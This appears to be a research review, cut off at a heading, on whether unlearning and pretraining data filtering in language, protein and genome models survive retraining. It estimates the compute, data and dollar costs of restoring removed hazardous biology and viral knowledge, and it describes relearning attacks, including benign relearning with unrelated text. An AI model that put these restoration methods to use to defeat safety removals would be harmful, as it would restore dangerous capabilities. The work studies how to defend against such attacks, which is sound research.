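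In one experiment, the model Yi-6B was made to forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. The strongest version of one method cut its accuracy on them from 78.9% to 66.2%, and relearning brought it back to about 77%. This alone is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the forgetting was mild and the model relearned from the same data it had forgotten, so it could have learned it afresh.

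Xu and colleagues compared the models' activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. They measured whether the main directions of variation in the activations had rotated, whether the activations had shifted as a whole, and whether the model still arranged different inputs in a similar way. They also used Fisher information to measure how sensitive the model was to changes in its weights. When forgetting was reversible, the representations stayed largely intact or recovered. They explain that small changes near the output can ruin a model's scores while leaving the underlying features intact.

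Repeated unlearning did more damage. After up to 100 successive removal requests, some models lost nearly all their abilities but regained them through relearning, while others, unlearned more aggressively, never recovered. For the models that relearning could restore, jailbreaks, prompts with worked examples and reducing the numerical precision of the weights all failed to bring the abilities back. A model can therefore appear to have lost knowledge in every prompt-based test even though relearning can recover it.

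"Irreversible" here means that relearning failed within a fixed budget. Xu and colleagues limited the relearning data to the size of the forgotten data, and some models classed as irreversible might prove reversible with a larger budget. They call their one case of targeted forgetting that relearning did not reverse "seemingly irreversible".

### Two students with the same answers

If unlearning made a model behave exactly like one that had never met the subject, it would be natural to assume that the knowledge was gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with small language models that they pretrained themselves, using English as the retain domain and Korean as the forget domain. The experiment had five steps:

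1. They trained a knowing model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean.
2. They trained an ignorant model of the same design on the billion English tokens alone. This was the never-trained reference, which they call the oracle.
3. They trained the knowing model to copy the ignorant model's predictions on both English and Korean text, until the two almost perfectly agreed.
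4. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the ignorant model in the same way.
5. They fine-tuned both students and the ignorant model on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, and compared how fast each one learned.

Both students were trained to copy the ignorant model's outputs, a process called distillation. Afterward, they gave nearly the same answers as that model, and no test of their answers could have told them apart. But the student that began as the knowing model learned Korean much faster than the student that began from random weights, which learned at about the same rate as the ignorant model. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern at all ten learning rates they tried.

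A repeat of the experiment used arithmetic and models with 300 million weights. The models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. Again, the student that had once known multiplication and division relearned them quickly.

All three models were trained on the same data in step 5, so one must have learned faster because of its starting weights. The 8 million tokens were less than 1% of the Korean text originally used to train the model that had learned Korean.

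It is less clear whether the fast student had kept Korean words and grammar but been blocked from using them, or only had weights from which Korean was easy to learn. In a blog post on the work, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper's lead author describes the weights as "already primed" for the capability. A held-out test could not settle this, because training on any sample of Korean teaches something about the rest of the language. The distinction does not affect an estimate of relearning cost, which is low either way.

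### Buying resistance with compute

A developer can unlearn a subject in the usual way, then distil the unlearned model into a student with random initial weights. The student learns to copy the unlearned model's behaviour without inheriting its weights. Lee and colleagues found that this made three unlearning methods, including RMU, much more resistant to relearning. In some cases, the student was almost as resistant as a model trained on filtered data.

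How well distillation works depends on the quality of the first step. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain about the forget domain left accuracies of 80% and 1.3%, and distillation worked better after it.

Distilling into a new model costs about as much as pretraining one, however. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, for unlearn, noise, distil on outputs. Instead of starting again from random weights, it damages the unlearned model part of the way:

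damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 with β = 1 nothing of it is left. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one until it has regained most of its useful abilities. The noise step in Tran and Woo's method uses almost the same formula.

More damage slows relearning but takes more compute to repair. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the repair compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. The value of β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights alone also worked. At its strongest, UNDO matched perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute of full retraining, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

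The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a published model that Google had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, but their budget limited distillation to 300 million tokens. With α = 0.25, the model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 49% after repair. With α = 0.6, the setting they had used for Korean and arithmetic, it fell to 25%, no better than guessing. UNDO did make the model slower to relearn the WMDP material, but other methods offered a similar tradeoff between resistance to relearning and lost ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair. This is plausible, since α = 0.6 had required about 35% of the pretraining data for Korean and 20% for arithmetic, but it remains untested because a longer repair would require a larger budget.

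A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* objected that the method is close to data filtering. A model unlearned with RMU produces noise on text that looks harmful, so it acts as a classifier, and the student learns nothing useful from the passages it picks out. A developer might therefore do better to train a good classifier and filter the data directly. The objection is reasonable for a developer who is about to pretrain anyway, but a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

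*Bitter Lessons* concludes more broadly that robust unlearning may always take a lot of compute, because a network stores many abilities in the same weights and removing one means rebuilding much of the structure. The experiments fit this view but are too small to establish it. The post allows for an exception if leading models become sparse and fully interpretable.

### Eliciting and teaching

Retraining elicits a capability if the weights already contained the necessary information, and teaches it if the information comes from the training data. The distinction matters because eliciting a capability does not require the dangerous material. Someone might restore the removed knowledge by retraining the model on a harmless part of the subject, or on other subjects.

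Counting information can sometimes distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. Picking the right answer from four equally likely options takes 2 bits, so answering 1,000 such unrelated questions takes 2,000 bits. Suppose a 20-character prompt raises a model's score from chance to perfect. At 8 bits per character, the prompt carries at most 160 bits, so at least 1,840 bits must have come from the model, even if whoever wrote the prompt knew all the answers.

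The smaller the intervention and the more knowledge it restores, the stronger the evidence that it elicited hidden knowledge rather than taught it anew. Most fine-tuning sets are far too large for this argument. Eight million tokens of virology text could contain the answers to 1,000 questions many times over, so teaching alone could explain a full recovery. The held-out test avoids this problem because the retraining data, however large, should contain no information about the answers.

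In practice, retraining often both uncovers hidden knowledge and teaches absent knowledge. A model might recall half of a removed subject once fine-tuning undoes the suppression and learn the other half from the retraining text. Testing the model separately on facts that the text contains and facts that it leaves out would give a rough idea of how much was hidden and how much was absent.

### Facts that follow from other facts

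Hidden knowledge is harder to tell from absent knowledge when a model lacks a fact but has learned other facts that together imply it. Suppose a training set says that an invented composer was born on 1 January 1900 and died aged 47, but never gives the year of death. A model trained on it can still infer that the composer died in 1947.

By Deeb and Roger's formula, information about the composer's year of death is present, because a different year would have meant a different birth date or age in the training data, and so different weights. But they limit the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, which excludes cases like this one. A held-out test could also mislead here. If retraining on other composers' years of death prompted the model to calculate this one from the birth date and age, the correct answer would look like a hidden memory.

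Comparison with a never-trained reference model solves part of the problem. If the reference has learned the birth date and the age, it will get the year right as often as the unlearned model does, which shows that the unlearning left no extra trace. Siddiqui and colleagues chose to study images partly because, they argue, language models can infer so much beyond their training data that extracting a fact doesn't always mean unlearning failed. But even when removal succeeds in this sense, a developer can't claim that the model is unable to provide the answer.

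A tester could change a premise to find out whether a model stored the year or worked it out. If the tester teaches the model that the composer was born in 1910, a model that calculates the year should answer 1957, and one that stored the year should still answer 1947. The check is imperfect because the model might not learn the new birth date, or learning it might change the stored answer.

Inferring missing knowledge also takes work, and how much depends on the model's ability as well as its data. One subtraction is trivial for any current model. A conclusion that requires combining dozens of findings from different papers may be too hard for one model and easy for its successor, even if both trained on the same filtered text. To prevent the stronger model from reaching that conclusion, the developer would also have to remove some of the premises, many of which belong to the ordinary science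 that the model is supposed to keep.

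## Compute needed to restore what was filtered out

A model that never saw a subject in training has no hidden knowledge of it, so it has to be taught the subject. Studies of filtering often report effective compute slowdown, which is easy to confuse with the compute needed for relearning. Slowdown measures how poorly a model learns the subject from the text the filter left in, before anyone supplies the missing text. A filter can produce an enormous slowdown even when teaching the model the missing text takes little compute.

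### Slowdown during pretraining

Rathi and Radford calculated the slowdown for their medical filter in four steps:

1. They trained unfiltered models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text.
2. They measured each model's loss on medical articles and plotted it against training compute. With both axes logarithmic, the losses fall roughly along a straight line.
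3. They trained a matching series of models on filtered text and measured the same loss.
4. For each filtered model, they used the line to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.

The slowdown is then

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For a model with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold when the filter dropped whole documents and more than 7,000-fold when it replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder. Both slowdowns grew steadily with model size.

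These ratios are easier to grasp in FLOPs. Training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, and the usual recipe for getting the most from a compute budget, which Rathi and Radford followed, uses roughly 20 tokens per weight. Their largest model would therefore have needed about

6 × 1.8 billion × 36 billion ≈ 390 exaFLOPs

where an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOPs. A slowdown of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model could have learned to predict medical text equally well with about 0.06 exaFLOPs. The filtered model's ignorance also showed in its answers. After some training on the question format, it scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its scores in subjects far from medicine held up.

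The direction of the effect is much more certain than the exact figure of 7,000. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, and 7,000 is nearly four. The matching point therefore seems to lie well below the smallest unfiltered model they trained, so the figure depends on the straight line continuing that far.

The slowdown also shrinks quickly when the filter makes mistakes. In models of up to 521 million weights, randomly mislabelling even a few more tokens made filtering much less effective. If a model can learn so much from a little leaked text, it will presumably also learn quickly from text chosen to teach it.

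### Fine-tuning back to parity

If a filter removed all the text about a subject and nothing in the remaining text touched on it, the filtered model would never learn the subject, so the slowdown would be infinite. Someone with textbooks on the subject could still fine-tune the model on them, using an amount of compute that depends on the textbooks and the size of the model. The slowdown reflects how far behind the filtered model starts and how little the remaining text helps, but not how much compute the model would need to catch up by training on better text.

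Rathi and Radford also measured the compute needed to restore filtered knowledge. They fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until the loss matched that of the unfiltered model, using the settings that reached it in the fewest steps. For comparison, they did the same with unfiltered models that had undergone the unlearning method RMU. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and replacing medical tokens took 13 times as many. A milder form of token filtering, in which the model receives the medical tokens as input but is never trained to predict them, took three times as many tokens to undo as RMU.

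RMU started with a much higher loss than any of the filters, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. It would have ranked as the strongest safeguard if loss had been measured only before fine-tuning.

The same experiments show that the slowdown and the amount of fine-tuning needed are only loosely connected. Switching from filtering documents to replacing tokens multiplied the slowdown by more than 200 but the fine-tuning needed by only about nine. Part of that ninefold increase may come from vocabulary, since a model that has only seen a placeholder in place of the medical words has to learn those words too.

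To convert FLOPs into dollars, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves 34% of its maximum of 989 trillion FLOPs per second and rents for $4 an hour. That is about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour, or $3.30 per exaFLOP. Training a 1.8-billion-weight model from scratch on data that includes medicine would then cost roughly $1,300 in computing. Relearning medicine in the filtered version need not cost more than that, even with a 7,000-fold slowdown.

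Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train one filtered model for the public and then add the missing material back for trusted users. They expect restoring the material to be fairly efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an adversary. Both would need about the same compute, so any difference has to come from their budgets, skills and access to the removed data.

The slowdown is still a useful measure of a filter because it indicates whether a model will learn the subject from text the filter missed as developers scale the model up. This matters for a hosted model, which outsiders can't retrain. For an open-weight model, the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge matters more.

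### Ten thousand steps and ten GPU-hours

O'Brien and colleagues tested much larger filtered models for much longer. Pretraining each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 H100s. They trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and used the rest of their compute for filtered versions.

Filtering lowered the models' scores by a clear but fairly small amount. On the stricter set of 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the two main filtered models scored 34% and 35%. Another test presented each option separately and counted the one the model rated most likely as its answer. The unfiltered model scored 36% on this test, and the filtered ones scored 24% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

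O'Brien and colleagues tried to close the gap by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 biology papers, including the papers behind WMDP's questions. The runs of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens went through this collection twice but did not close the gap. The team also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that, like RMU, scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as the models with such safeguards.

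The difference between filtering and circuit breaking was even clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, a sign that it had only hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve.

As a test of safeguards, 10,000 steps was exceptionally long. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that had tried to extract hazardous biology from models by fine-tuning, and the longest runs in most of them were under 1,600 steps. As an amount of computing, it was small:

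6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 13 exaFLOPs

At the conversion rate above, that is about ten GPU-hours and $42.

Maiwald and colleagues reached a similar figure from the hardware time. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, a somewhat newer chip, for fine-tuning that included two runs adjusting every weight and two adjusting only a small set of added weights. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run takes close to ten GPU-hours and costs $50 at $5 an hour, and they conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. If the 17 hours instead refer to each run separately, one run would cost $170. The lower estimate fits the FLOP calculation better, because 34 GPU-hours for a single run would mean the chips were working at only about a tenth of their maximum speed.

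A more important gap in the estimate is that the filtered models were still behind when the runs stopped, although Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance. The $50 therefore covers the longest attack anyone tried on these models, which achieved only a partial recovery. Full recovery by the same method would cost more, perhaps much more if repeating the same papers brought diminishing returns. Even so, a run five times as long would cost only $200 to $250.

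The two papers agree on the measurements but choose different comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues compare the filter with other safeguards, which typically fail within several hundred steps. On a model of this size, 300 steps would cost about $1.35. Raising that to more than $40 is a big improvement in resistance, about 30-fold, but almost anyone could still afford it. Reporting the result in steps shows the improvement but obscures how little each step costs.

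O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bottleneck. Maiwald and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

The unfiltered model got only 43% of the stricter questions right, so an attacker who fully restored the knowledge that was filtered out would still have a model that fails most of them. The cost of restoring a much more knowledgeable model could be quite different.

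### The bill for protein models

Maiwald and colleagues set out to measure a complete recovery. They used protein language models, which train on chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text. The models learn by filling in amino acids that have been hidden. Biologists use them to predict, for instance, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

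The researchers pretrained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed 4.8% of the training sequences: every viral protein and any close relatives. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins themselves, which made up less than 1%. Both filters hurt the larger models more. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained with the narrower filter improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations. On other proteins, the filtered models improved as much as the unfiltered ones.

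They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Restoring the 3-billion-weight model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79. The range is wide because they scored that model at only four points during fine-tuning. Restoring its ability to predict the effects of mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $24. The models with 8 and 35 million weights had already caught up when first scored, at a cost of less than 15 cents.

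The $79 estimate is also high because it comes from the group of viral proteins that took longest to restore, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria. In the model with 650 million weights, restoring that group took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, while restoring proteins from viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. A single average over the forget domain would have hidden this difference, and a model may relearn the most worrying part of a domain first.

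The restored models were not noticeably worse than the originals. At 650 million weights, fine-tuning closed a gap of about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss) on viral proteins and raised the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.026 nats. Maiwald and colleagues also trained a restored 3-billion-weight model and an unfiltered one on laboratory measurements of mutations. The two were almost equally accurate afterward, which suggests that the recovery extended beyond the test score used to define it.

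These results are stronger evidence about recovery than those from O'Brien and colleagues, because the fine-tuning continued until the gap had closed. Their relevance to chatbots is less certain, because a protein model does one narrow job and its missing data is available in public databases in the form the model needs. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so they cannot tell how much the compute needed for recovery would vary between runs.

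### Knowledge confined to removable parts

Filtering is wasteful for a developer who wants to withhold a subject from the public but offer it to, say, vaccine researchers, because each combination of subjects requires its own pretraining run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead train one model on all the data and confine each sensitive subject to a part that the developer can remove. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

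A standard language model consists of many layers, each containing a block of weights that does much of the processing. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject:

layer output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, both the core and the virology module process it. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiments), so most of what is specific to virology should end up in the module. On ordinary text, training always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works both with and without it.

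Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. With GRAM's modules for the unwanted subjects removed, the model closely matched models trained on filtered data. Training the filtered models took five pretraining runs, compared with one for GRAM.

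They measured ignorance with a compute ratio, which is the inverse of the slowdown. It is the fraction of an unfiltered model's training run needed to reach the filtered model's loss, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a slowdown of 2. The slowdowns they report are far smaller than those of Rathi and Radford. For example, filtering four topics out of a set of children's stories gave a ratio of 0.78, a slowdown of only 1.3.

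Most of this difference probably comes from the test text. Rathi and Radford removed non-medical tokens from the articles they tested on, while Roland and colleagues scored whole passages, which are full of ordinary words that any model can predict. Slowdowns from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used comparable test text.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same small sample of the removed subject and recorded the best result. The usual method measures how much retraining a model needs to reach a set level of recovery, whereas this test fixes the amount of retraining data and compares the recovery. On the children's stories, GRAM's compute ratio rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and the filtered models' ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.87. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible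 about the unwanted material. A model treated with it went from 0.84 to 0.98, almost matching the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning also reversed most of the unlearning in the 800-million-weight models.

GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when labels were missing. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text, so the model learns from it. In GRAM, every module is active on unlabelled text, and a module that already handles virology seems to absorb most of what the paper teaches. With half the labels missing, GRAM kept the compute ratio on removed subjects down to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. No developer will have perfect labels, so this advantage may matter more than the close match under ideal conditions.

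An earlier method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), also reserves some weights for the unwanted subject and deletes them after training. Undoing it took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as undoing RMU. This result is hard to compare with the factors of 1.5 for document filtering and 13 for replacing tokens, because the experiments used different models and subjects. RMU also takes very few steps to undo, so seven times as many may still be few.

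Removable modules create a security problem that filtering does not. Switching a module back on fully restores the model's knowledge of its subject, without any training. For an open-weight release, the developer can delete the modules first, and an outsider then needs roughly as much compute to relearn the subject as with a filtered model. But a thief who copied a hosted model with its modules attached would need no compute for relearning.

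### Whether larger models are harder to restore

The largest models in these experiments are far smaller than leading ones, so it matters how the compute needed to restore filtered knowledge changes with model size. The studies seem to disagree. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, and that this relative amount fell fastest for RMU. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more, and they note the contradiction.

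Both papers use a relative cost. A given model needs the same number of FLOPs for each token in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so its size cancels out:

relative cost = fine-tuning tokens / pretraining tokens

The two teams used different denominators for this fraction. Rathi and Radford increased the pretraining text in proportion to model size, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. If a model ten times larger needed twice as many tokens to recover, the fraction would fall to a fifth of its value with the first method and double with the second.

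The published details are enough to redo the calculation for the protein models. The table covers the group of viral proteins on which recovery was slowest, with fine-tuning tokens calculated from the steps between which each model recovered. The last column is based on 20 tokens per weight instead of the actual 315 billion tokens.

| Weights | Compute to recover | Cost | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of 315 billion tokens | Share at 20 tokens per weight |
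|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1.00–1.50 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | 9–13% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 7–8% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.3–2.2% |

Changing only the assumed pretraining budget is enough to turn a rising trend into a falling one. The table also shows a clear rise only between 150 and 650 million weights. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the ranges for fine-tuning tokens overlap, so the larger model may have needed no more tokens than the smaller one. It used more compute mainly because each token took about four times as much compute to process.

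This does not prove that the budgets caused the disagreement. The last column assumes that the models would have needed the same fine-tuning after a much shorter pretraining, which is doubtful. In the 650-million-weight model, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 pretraining steps to 0.147 after 150,000. Shorter pretraining would have left smaller gaps to close, and the smallest models would have had their pretraining cut the most, so the real decline would probably be gentler than in the table. The teams also tuned differently, since Rathi and Radford looked for the fastest settings at each size, while Maiwald and colleagues used one recipe throughout. Pretraining the same models under both budgets would show whether the budgets caused the disagreement.

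The third trend, reported by Roland and colleagues, is that both filtering and GRAM became more resistant to fine-tuning as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. However, the test became weaker for larger models, because the fine-tuning sample stayed at about 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew. Under their recipe, the sample would equal about 20% of the text on each sensitive subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. They expected resistance to rise for this reason, so the result is little help in estimating how much compute it would take to restore a large model completely.

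For a safety argument, the absolute amount of compute needed to restore the filtered knowledge matters more than that amount as a share of pretraining compute. The absolute amount can rise even as the share falls. Pretraining compute grew roughly 900-fold between the smallest and largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, so the share would have had to fall by the same factor for the absolute amount to stay level.

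How quickly the cost rises with model size depends on whether larger models need more tokens. A model with a trillion weights, all active on every token, would be about 330 times the size of the largest protein model. If it needed the same number of fine-tuning tokens, restoring it would cost about $16,000 to $26,000 at the same prices. If the number of tokens grew in proportion to its size, the cost would be $5 million to $9 million. The falling share that Rathi and Radford found suggests a cost below the higher range, though extrapolating this far is very uncertain. The higher range would also require training on at least 260 billion tokens about the removed subject, while O'Brien and colleagues got 305 million by training twice on the papers they used.

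## How much data relearning takes, and who has it

Almost anyone can buy compute, since a thousand hours on an H100 cost $4,000 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume. The data may be much harder to get. If only ten unpublished laboratory reports contain the missing knowledge, an outsider who lacks them can train for a thousand hours on other data without restoring it.

The sample cost of relearning is the number of examples, of a stated kind, that it takes to bring a model back to the recovery threshold. In symbols:

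N(M, k) = the smallest number of distinct examples of kind k with which some procedure in P brings model M to a score of at least τ

If no number of examples of that kind would be enough, N is infinite.

Training can use more compute without more data by repeating examples. In their longest runs, O'Brien and colleagues went through the same papers twice, and a third pass would have increased compute by half without adding any papers. The amount of data needed also depends on model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models learned more from each example, but filtering had also left them further behind. Up to 650 million weights, the wider gap outweighed the faster learning, so larger models did not catch up from fewer examples as the researchers had expected them to.

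The data used for relearning ranges roughly from the removed text itself, through other text on the same subject and loosely related text, to unrelated text. The less related the text is, the easier it usually is to find. If unrelated text can undo a safeguard, the need for data provides no protection.

### Jogging an unlearned model's memory

Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test relies on an effect that *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) called benign relearning, in which retraining restores answers that the retraining text does not contain. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues made a small model forget ten invented authors from TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about such authors. They then retrained it on some of the removed questions, leaving out every question that mentioned one chosen book by each author. After light unlearning, the retrained model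 could again name the missing books more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made the titles harder to recover, and retraining for more than 40 steps made the results worse.

To relearn hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues used none of the removed text. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found related public articles, and had a language model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure that none of this text directly answered a test question. In one example, a model's answer scored 8 before unlearning, 1 after it, and 8 again after retraining on two public articles. GPT-4 scored the answers on how relevant they were to the question, so the scores don't show that the restored answer was correct or useful to a weapon-maker.

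*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining text about the forgotten topic loses most of its advantage over other text when every model gets the same number of training steps and is judged by its best score along the way. The paper re-examined BLUR, a later benchmark in which text close to the forgotten topic had restored the most and filler text the least. That result had seemed to confirm that retraining text has to be about the right subject. But BLUR's sets of text differed in size, and each model had gone through its set once, so models with larger sets had received more training steps. With equal steps, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter in BLUR's Harry Potter test.

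Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form matters more than topic. They tested this on TOFU by making a model forget ten authors and then asking for the authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same form as the test, but of different authors. They measured how similar two sentences were in form by counting edits:

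similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other / length of the longer sentence)

The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the right authors. The name questions also restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested. In one comparison, the name questions restored names after only a few steps, while the questions about the right authors restored none even after many.

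The name questions came from the material the model was supposed to keep, so retraining on them taught it no new facts. The model probably just relearned to answer that type of question, and the stored names then came out. TOFU may exaggerate the effect, since its questions follow templates, unlike papers on virology. The study also suggests paraphrasing the forget set into many different forms before unlearning, which made the names harder to bring back and sped up the forgetting.

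These results show that the number of examples needed for relearning does little to protect an unlearned model. The examples only have to undo a block on the knowledge, so they can be few, public and unrelated to it. A test of unlearning therefore has to vary the form of the retraining text as well as its subject. A model that doesn't recover the knowledge after retraining on a thousand virology papers might recover it after retraining on a few dozen multiple-choice questions about geography.

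### Text that has to carry the knowledge

A filtered model has no block to undo, so retraining text helps only if it supplies some of the missing knowledge. This fits the earlier result from O'Brien and colleagues, in which Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but didn't help filtered models relearn. They used the same settings as in their runs on biology papers and changed only the text. Mixing Wikipedia text into the biology papers didn't help either.

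Some researchers regard retraining on unrelated text as an exceptionally easy attack because it requires no specialist data. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could also accidentally restore knowledge that someone else had suppressed, and not notice.

A higher test score may not mean that a model has relearned what was removed. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues taught the filtered models false biology, hoping this would protect them better than leaving a gap in their knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers in two ways, one with errors that a layperson would not notice and one with drastic changes and constant references to school-level cell biology. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. False statements should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the training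 made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

Training a model on false text about the same subject would be a useful control for any relearning experiment. If false text raises the model's score by four points and true text raises it by ten, perhaps only six of the ten points come from relearned facts. Without the control, a tester could conclude that loosely related text restores knowledge when it only improves test-taking.

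### Genome models with missing viruses

The most detailed evidence on how similar relearning data must be to the missing data comes from biology, where similarity can be measured by how closely two viruses are related. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data so that the public model would not help anyone design viruses that infect people.

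In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained a version of the model with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each letter. DNA has four letters, so guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Retraining lowered the median perplexity on those genomes from 3.84, barely better than guessing, to 2.16.

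The model's perplexity on 12 other viral genomes it had not seen fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. A control model retrained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between 3.55 and 3.73 was not statistically significant. The model had learned its 110 examples well, but it is unclear how much it learned about human viruses in general.

A second test used the virus that causes COVID-19, which was also missing from the retraining data. The task was to pick out mutations that help the virus escape antibodies. Guessing ranks such a mutation above one without this effect 50% of the time. The retrained model did so 59% of the time and a specialised tool 80%, while the original model and the control did no better than guessing. Black and colleagues conclude that retraining can partly restore the capability. It is impossible to say how much, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists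 for comparison.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used the same model to test how far learning carries over between related viruses. Each time, they retrained it on one group of viruses and tested it on a related, held-out group. A genus is a set of closely related species, and a family is a set of related genera.

| Retraining data | Held back | Result |
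|---|---|---|
| 17,055 sequences from one papillomavirus genus | One species of that genus | As predictable as ordinary DNA within 50 steps |
| 2,618 sequences from one herpesvirus genus | One species of that genus | As predictable as ordinary DNA within 50 steps |
| 17,761 sequences from the papillomavirus family | One genus of that family | Perplexity about 20% lower after 1,000 steps, but still above that of ordinary DNA |
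| 8,111 sequences from the herpesvirus family | One genus of that family | No significant improvement after 2,000 steps |

"Ordinary DNA" here means harmless sequences of a type that Evo 2 was trained on. The 50 steps took 0.72 GPU-hours, or about $3. In the herpesvirus tests, 2,618 sequences from the right genus were enough for relearning, while three times as many from neighbouring genera had no effect. The number of examples mattered much less than how closely they were related to the target. Withholding a single species would therefore protect very little, since its close relatives can be used instead.

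Labels can also matter more than the quantity of data. Wei and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from a model's activations, to laboratory results on how lethal influenza strains are to mice. With only 37 labelled strains and no retraining, the best correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.46. Retraining Evo 2 on 93,844 unlabelled influenza sequences improved this by only 5%.

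Wei and colleagues take the 0.46 as a sign that Evo 2 had picked up dangerous knowledge despite the filter. But in their control, the same kind of probe reached about 0.26 on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. A good deal of the signal therefore seems to come from the labels and from simple patterns in the sequences. They also say that Evo 2's abilities remain modest and that nobody could readily exploit them.

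### Withholding one family

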